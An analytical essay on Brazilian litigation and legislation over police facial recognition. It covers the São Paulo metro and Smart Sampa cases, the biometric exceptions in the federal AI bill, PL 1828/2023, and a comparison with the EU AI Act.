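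The company appealed, describing facial identification as a small part of a system meant mainly to detect crowding, people on the tracks and abandoned objects. It said the system would identify faces only in specific cases, such as a missing person, a crime on the premises or a court order, and would overwrite recordings after 30 days. On 12 April the appeal judge Maria Laura Tavares declined to lift the injunction while the appeal was pending. She reasoned only that the system was not yet running, so the metro lost nothing by waiting (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo, 2022).

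Sheila de Carvalho, who coordinated Artigo 19's legal work, told Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (2022) that the decision could influence how courts across Brazil apply the LGPD. But the injunction lasts only until a court changes it or decides the case, so it is not a permanent ban on facial recognition in the metro. It also depended heavily on the metro's poor paperwork. A further order from Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo (2022) shows that the case was still before the trial judge at the end of July 2022.

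### The challenges to Smart Sampa

The campaign was more directly involved in the dispute over Smart Sampa. The city opened its tender plans to public consultation in August 2022. On 22 November, Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira published a note objecting to the plan to connect 20,000 new cameras by 2024, at an estimated R$70 million a year. An earlier network of 3,500 cameras, City Câmeras, had been suspended since mid-2021 after criticism that it did not work.

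According to the note, the tender's cameras would read number plates, detect movement and recognize faces, including faces partly hidden by glasses or a beard. The system could store each face with the date, time and address, and cross-check this with databases from health, education, traffic and police bodies. It could also track people classed as suspicious by their movements, their activities or features such as colour. This tracking is in one respect more worrying than checking faces against a watchlist, because it relies on an idea of what a suspicious person looks like and needs no warrant or named suspect.

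Mayor Ricardo Nunes answered critics of the technology by promising that municipal guards would review the results. The campaign asked the city to suspend the tender and hold public hearings so that the people most affected could take part.

On 24 March 2023 the internet-policy group LAPIN filed a complaint with the municipal audit court, which oversees the city's spending. CESeC, Coding Rights and AqualtuneLab, all signatories of the campaign's letter, joined the complaint, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Black organization Instituto Peregum and Uneafro Brasil. Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira asked the public to support the complaint but was not a complainant.

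A different case briefly stopped the tender. It was an *ação popular*, which any voter can bring against an unlawful act of government. The lead claimant was Silvia Ferraro, a PSOL city councillor who also seems to be on Coding Rights' list of #SaiDaMinhaCara legislators. She and her co-claimants argued that the system would discriminate by race and gender. Judge Luis Manuel Fonseca Pires suspended the tender on 18 May 2023, five days before the auction.

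The judge's most interesting argument in the order from Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo (2023) concerns the burden of proof. Brazilian administrative law presumes that official acts are legitimate. If a city system flags someone as a fugitive, the alert takes on some of that authority, and people's trust in supposedly neutral technology strengthens it. The person flagged then has to prove the machine wrong, which reverses the presumption of innocence. Even if the software were unbiased, this argument would apply to any alert that an officer or a court accepted without checking.

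His factual evidence was weaker. He relied on the 2019 figure that 90% of the people arrested were Black, despite its small sample. He also cited the case of the American actor Michael B. Jordan, whose picture appeared among the suspects in a massacre in Ceará, as a gross error of facial recognition. The case involved photographic recognition, as a speaker had correctly said at a City Council hearing in November 2022 (Câmara Municipal de São Paulo, 2022).

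Fonseca Pires found no definitive obstacle to using such technology in public policy, but said that detailed legal rules had to come before the purchase. He cited several bills as evidence that the law was unsettled. One was PL 419/2022, a proposal to restrict facial recognition by the city government, which proved useful in court even though it had not passed. He did not endorse a ban, and his position was close to the moratorium that the campaign rejects as too little.

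The appeal court soon lifted the suspension. The city signed a contract with a private consortium later in 2023, and facial recognition began operating in 2024. No ruling since then has ended the programme, and its cost has grown. Pablo Nunes puts it at R$10 million a month, or R$120 million a year, well above the 2022 estimate.

Before Carnival in 2025, public defenders also recommended suspending facial recognition during the festivities. A draft motion in the Assembleia Legislativa do Estado de São Paulo (2025) condemned the recommendation on the grounds that security is also a fundamental right and that the technology had helped find missing people.

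### Ban the Scan and the limits of local power

Amnesty International launched its Ban the Scan campaign in January 2021, starting in New York with local civil-liberties groups. According to Fernandes and colleagues, the campaign demands an end to government use of facial recognition, which is broader than the police use that Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira opposes.

In New York, Amnesty lobbied for local and state bills. With the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a local privacy group, it also asked the police for documents on the surveillance of Black Lives Matter protests in 2020. The police refused, the groups sued, and in 2022 a state judge ordered the release of about 2,700 documents. Volunteers also mapped thousands of street cameras that the police could use with facial recognition. The campaign did not win a ban on police use in its first years.

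A lawsuit seeking police records might achieve less in Brazil, because a court cannot order the police to release figures that nobody has collected. Pablo Nunes told Brasil de Fato in 2022 that the police forces his researchers asked did not count how many people their systems had identified correctly or wrongly. The metro claimants' preliminary action shows that a similar lawsuit can still obtain contracts and technical specifications.

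The bigger difference is that New York City controls its main police force, so a city law can bind it. In Brazil, the states run the military police, who patrol the streets, and the civil police, who investigate crimes. A city like São Paulo has only a municipal guard. A municipal ban could end facial recognition in Smart Sampa but leave the state police free to use their own system on the same streets.

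A state ban has the opposite gap, because PL 385/2022 would bind state bodies and their contractors, but Smart Sampa belongs to the city. One clause would forbid the state to permit facial recognition by any public or private body within its territory, but Brazilian cities have constitutional autonomy, and a court might not let the state overrule a city through that clause. Campaigners would therefore need to win in both legislatures to remove police facial recognition from any street in the city. Even then, Congress could pass a federal law that overrides both bans. Since 2022 the constitution has also reserved legislation on personal data to the federal level. Opponents could challenge a local ban on that ground, though a local law authorizing the cameras could face the same objection.

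## Facial recognition in Brazil's federal AI bill

A federal law could bind every police force in Brazil, which no city or state law can do. PL 2338/2023, the country's general AI bill, would ban live facial recognition, which it calls real-time remote biometric identification. The bill classes it as an excessive risk, its category for prohibited uses of AI. The ban has exceptions, which were wider in the text the Senate passed in 2024 than in the bill it received in 2023.

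### From the jurists' draft to the Senate vote

The bill began as a draft by a commission of jurists. Coalizão Direitos na Rede sent the commission the campaign's open letter in June 2022, but the draft, delivered that December, did not include the total ban the campaign wanted. It would have let the police use continuous remote identification in public places only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorized it as part of the prosecution of an individual. Even then, the police could have used it only to pursue a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years, to look for a victim or missing person, or to respond to a crime in progress.

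Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed the draft as a bill in May 2023 and kept this rule as Article 15. Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023) lists privacy and non-discrimination among the bill's foundations, alongside innovation and free enterprise. Because the specific federal law it required did not exist, Article 15 would have worked like a moratorium, stopping live facial recognition until Congress passed one. The campaign had rejected a moratorium as too little, but Article 15 was much stricter than the restriction the Senate eventually approved.

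Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued in *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that developers had to build in transparency and diversity from the design stage, or the law would end up endorsing structural discrimination. A temporary Senate committee then took over the bill. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, considered it alongside several other bills, including a ten-article one from the Chamber of Deputies that set out general principles for AI.

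His preliminary draft moved the excessive-risk uses to Article 13. In May 2024 the campaign, the coalition and their allies sent the committee proposed amendments to the draft. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) objected to its treatment of police facial recognition and its "surprisingly permissive" rules on autonomous weapons, and asked the committee to restore part of the original list of high-risk systems. That list had included biometric identification in general, so restoring that entry would have put stricter duties on any facial recognition that remained legal.

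In another open letter, covered in Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*, the coalition urged Brazil to pass the bill and add a ban on police facial recognition. This probably weakened its bargaining position, because senators could leave out the ban and still expect its support for the rest. Before the vote, André Fernandes, a coalition member who directs a law and technology institute in Recife, told Brasil de Fato that the text had improved but still had gaps, and he singled out police facial recognition as especially dangerous.

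The committee received almost 200 amendments and approved the bill without a roll call after the parties reached a deal. The full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The Senado Federal record shows that officials attached a revised text nine days later and sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. The final version prohibited developing the banned systems as well as deploying and using them. But senators had dropped the requirement for a separate federal law and added open arrest warrants as a ground for live searches.

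### What Article 13 allows

The campaign cites the biometric rule as item VII of Article 13, apparently its number in an earlier draft. It is item IV in the text before the Chamber, which Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) reprints. The item prohibits remote biometric identification in real time in spaces accessible to the public, except for:

- a) Criminal investigations and trials, if a judge gives reasoned authorization in advance. There must be reasonable signs that the person took part in the offence and no other available way to obtain the evidence. The offence must not be a minor one, which in Brazilian law generally means one with a maximum sentence of two years or less.
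- b) Searches for crime victims and missing people, and situations involving a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. The exception does not require a court's permission.
- c) Crimes in progress that carry a prison sentence of more than two years. The police must inform a judge immediately.
- d) The recapture of escaped defendants and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other restrictive court orders. There is no minimum seriousness of offence and no separate authorization for the search.

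A further paragraph requires each use to be proportionate and strictly necessary, with due process, judicial control and protection against discrimination. The responsible official must also review the software's result. The bill as filed required this review before any action against the person identified, but the Senate text omits that condition. An officer could therefore argue that police may stop someone first and compare the photographs afterwards, as they did with Natan at Bonsucesso station.

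Exception (d) covers a city that connects its street cameras to the national database of arrest warrants and checks every passer-by throughout the year, which is roughly how Smart Sampa finds fugitives. It applies whether the warrant is for murder or unpaid child support. The exception does not require the city to choose particular places, limit the search to a few days or ask a judge to approve the scanning.

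A judge has already ordered each arrest, as a defender of the text could point out, but that judge considered one person's case and decided nothing about the thousands of others whose faces the cameras process to find that person. Under the bill as filed, the city would have had to wait for a federal law and then obtain an authorization linked to an individual prosecution. It would have had trouble meeting that condition with a standing search for everyone on a list.

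The words "strictly necessary" leave some room for a challenge. A public defender could argue that a city does not need to scan millions of faces to find a father who owes child support. A court might agree, or it might hold that Congress already permitted such scans by listing arrest warrants as an exception.

The exceptions for crimes in progress and missing people provide a better argument for a ban than most of the error statistics. They are mostly useful to a city that already has a camera network, because a city can't install one in time to respond to a crime in progress. Once the network exists, whether a search is permitted or forbidden depends largely on which photographs an operator loads into the watchlist.

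### Do the exceptions cover every police use?

Rodrigues reports on a survey by CESeC and public defender researchers, who concluded that the Senate's exceptions work in practice as "a broad authorization" for these systems. In August 2025 the coalition wrote that the exceptions would legalize much of the use already under way in Brazil. By December, the coalition and the campaign were claiming that the exceptions covered all current uses in policing and criminal prosecution.

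The August version is more accurate. Police who run live searches for suspects without a judge's approval would have to start asking for it, unless another exception applied. São Paulo's tender plans included tracking people whom software classes as suspicious by their movements. None of the exceptions covers this if the system also identifies them. Exception (d) does allow searches for fugitives, the use governments advertise most.

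The bill's ban covers only real-time identification, so police could still use facial recognition to search recorded video. The coalition's proposed amendment would remove all four exceptions but leave that gap open, because it prohibits only real-time remote identification in public spaces, and only "for public-security purposes". This is much narrower than the ban demanded in the 2022 open letter.

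The amendment is also narrower than the Senate text in one respect. The Senate's prohibition does not mention the police, so on its face it also applies to shops, banks and football stadiums that identify people in real time. The coalition's wording would remove many of those private uses from the ban, which is consistent with a campaign about policing.

The coalition also complains that the excepted uses fall into a "regulatory limbo". The bill's main oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, but it lists live facial recognition as prohibited and does not assign it a risk level when an exception makes it legal. The high-risk entry on biometrics covers emotion recognition, not matching a face to a warrant. Article 12 also makes it optional for operators to assess their system's risk level before using it.

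Some governance rules would still apply. The safeguards in Article 13 would bind the police, and regulators could later add excepted facial recognition to the high-risk list, after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis. Adding one sentence to the bill that classes every excepted use as high risk would close most of the gap and should be easier to win than a ban.

Article 13 also does little to fill the gap in data-protection law. The LGPD calls for a separate law on public-security data, not yet passed, that must set proportionate and strictly necessary measures with due process. Article 13 repeats much of this wording but does not specify the measures, such as how soon police must delete the faces of people who are not wanted or who audits the watchlist. It also says the LGPD applies "where appropriate", but the LGPD largely exempts the police.

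The exemption is partial. According to the campaign and the coalition, the LGPD's principles and rights still apply to policing, a position the ANPD endorsed in a 2023 technical note. The LGPD also limits how private companies handle public-security data and requires a public body to supervise them. Those limits already matter for camera networks run by a private consortium, whatever happens to the AI bill.

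### The rapporteur and the campaign's reply

The Chamber created a special committee on the bill in April 2025, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the centre-right party PP as rapporteur. On 26 November he called the Senate text "too restrictive" and said that limiting facial recognition would affect essential sectors such as public security. This account of his reasons comes from his opponents, in Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), whose title gives the wrong year for the bill. A summary of Folha de S.Paulo's *Facial Recognition* (2025) also quotes "too restrictive".

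Ribeiro's reason is weak because the Senate text already lets police look for fugitives, missing people and suspects in serious crimes. He would have a better case if he pointed to stadiums and shops, where the prohibition seems to apply largely without exception. He could also argue that waiting for a judge would delay some urgent investigations, although the exception for threats to life would cover the most serious cases.

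The campaign and the coalition replied in December 2025, arguing that matching the whole population against criminal databases imposes a collective "penalty of suspicion" and that wrongful arrests could make the state liable for damages. They also described contracts in Goiás worth millions that went to newly opened companies with no evident expertise, usually without competitive bidding. They wanted independent studies, public consultation and an impact assessment before any government adopted the technology.

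But they asked Ribeiro to "create mechanisms to regulate the use" of facial recognition in public spaces, not to ban it, and ended by requesting control mechanisms and limits. Four months earlier, the coalition had asked deputies for a ban without exceptions and had cited the campaign by name.

The December request looks more like a fallback than a change of mind. The rapporteur was moving away from the Senate's limits, so keeping them had become a goal in itself. The statement also calls the use of biometrics for prosecution and mass surveillance manifestly unconstitutional, which groups that had come to accept it under better rules would be unlikely to say. But it never says that regulation is the signatories' second choice, so a deputy who wants to authorize the cameras can quote the campaign as asking for regulation and then offer a few mild rules.

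INCLO, the civil-liberties network, avoids this problem in the principles that Conectas and Instituto da Hora published in Portuguese in 2025. It calls for a ban on police use as well as setting out 18 minimum standards. These are also much stricter than a general request for limits:

- Police may not run facial recognition on live or recorded video.
- A judge must authorize each use in advance. In an urgent case, a senior officer independent of the investigation can approve it, but the police must still apply to a judge within 48 hours.
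- Officers may not question, detain or arrest someone because of a match alone. A match combined with a witness picking the person out of a line-up is not enough either.
- The authorities must notify people of misidentifications and report on them every year, and an independent oversight body must exist before the system starts.

These standards would allow a detective to search a database with a still photograph but would make the citywide search for people with warrants illegal. The campaign could accept them as a fallback and still rule out the practice it objects to most. The wording was already available in Portuguese when the campaign wrote to Ribeiro.

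By June 2026 Ribeiro had still not finished his report. Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, ruled out a vote that week and said deputies also needed to talk to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other bills attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

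If the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes but cannot add new rules. The Chamber is therefore the campaign's last chance to get a total ban into this bill. If deputies loosen the exceptions instead, the campaign may ask senators to reject the changes and keep the Senate's version, which it has criticized since 2024.

### A separate bill that permits the cameras

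A narrower bill, PL 1828/2023, has moved faster. Deputy Rodrigo Gambale wrote it to authorize facial recognition cameras in stations, train carriages, streets and government offices across the country. The Chamber's public security committee backed it with a substitute text. On 26 August 2025, deputies approved an urgent procedure that let the bill go to the floor before four other committees had given their opinions. Isnaldo Bulhões Jr. became its rapporteur in April 2026, according to a floor agenda from Câmara dos Deputados (2026).

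Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026) describes Bulhões's July draft, which turned a simple authorization into a set of rules. The draft would permit facial recognition in bus, rail and metro stations, on platforms and in carriages, on public roads and in public buildings. It would require transparency, data security and respect for fundamental rights, and prohibit mass surveillance. Public bodies and transport companies could sign agreements to connect their systems.

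The permission and the prohibition are hard to reconcile. Checking every passenger in a metro station against a watchlist is what the campaign means by mass surveillance. If a court adopted that definition, the prohibition would override most of the permission. A court is more likely to assume that Congress meant to allow the uses it expressly listed, and to apply the prohibition only to more extreme practices, such as tracking everyone's movements across a city.

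The July draft has stricter rules than the AI bill on using facial recognition to find missing people. A relative or a competent authority would have to make a formal request, and the search would have a time limit and leave an auditable record. The AI bill's exception for missing people has none of these conditions. The draft's rule is sensible, and it would still let families get help finding missing relatives, which is the strongest argument against a total ban.

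Deputies could still change the draft before the vote. The Chamber later approved the bill, which reached the Senate at the end of August. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026), it sets general rules for facial recognition and other automated biometric identification by public bodies and by operators of essential public services. On 1 September, the Senate had not yet decided which committees would examine it.

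For the campaign, this bill is in some ways a bigger threat than the AI bill. The AI bill prohibits live searches unless a police force shows that an exception applies. This bill starts by listing where cameras may operate, which would give the police a general legal basis they now lack. If Congress passed both, courts would have to decide whether permission to film in stations and streets also allowed live searches that the AI bill prohibits.

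### The European campaign and the EU rule

Campaigners in Europe made a similar demand and also ended up with a ban with many exceptions. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of European civil-society groups that started in 2020, wanted to end biometric mass surveillance by governments and companies. It launched a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition that the European Commission must answer if a million people sign. The petition had roughly 80,000 signatures by the August 2022 deadline.

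The failed petition did not end the campaign's influence. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live remote identification in public spaces, but national governments insisted on exceptions for the police in the final negotiations. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits live identification by law enforcement unless it is strictly necessary for a listed purpose. The differences from Brazil are mostly in the conditions:

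| | Brazil's bill as filed (2023) | Senate text (2024) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding suspects | Crimes with a maximum sentence over two years | Any offence above the minor category, if no other evidence is available | Listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Open arrest warrants | No separate exception | All warrants | Only for the listed crimes |
| Missing people | With a judge's authorization | No authorization required | With authorization |
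| Who approves a search | A judge, in every case | A judge, for investigations and trials only | A judge or independent authority, in every case |
| Separate law needed first | Yes | No | Yes, in each country |

In an emergency, European police can start a search without authorization if they request it within 24 hours. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and limit the search by time, place and person. They can use live identification only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, and they cannot make a decision with adverse legal effects on that person based on a match alone.

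Brazil's Senate text allows a permanent search of a whole city for everyone with an open warrant, which would fail several of the EU rule's tests. The EU rule is far from what Reclaim Your Face wanted, since it lets governments keep the cameras and leaves searches of recorded video to weaker rules. But its two most important conditions, a separate law and independent approval for every search, were in the Brazilian bill when Pacheco filed it. Deputies who will not vote for a ban could restore those conditions from the original bill.
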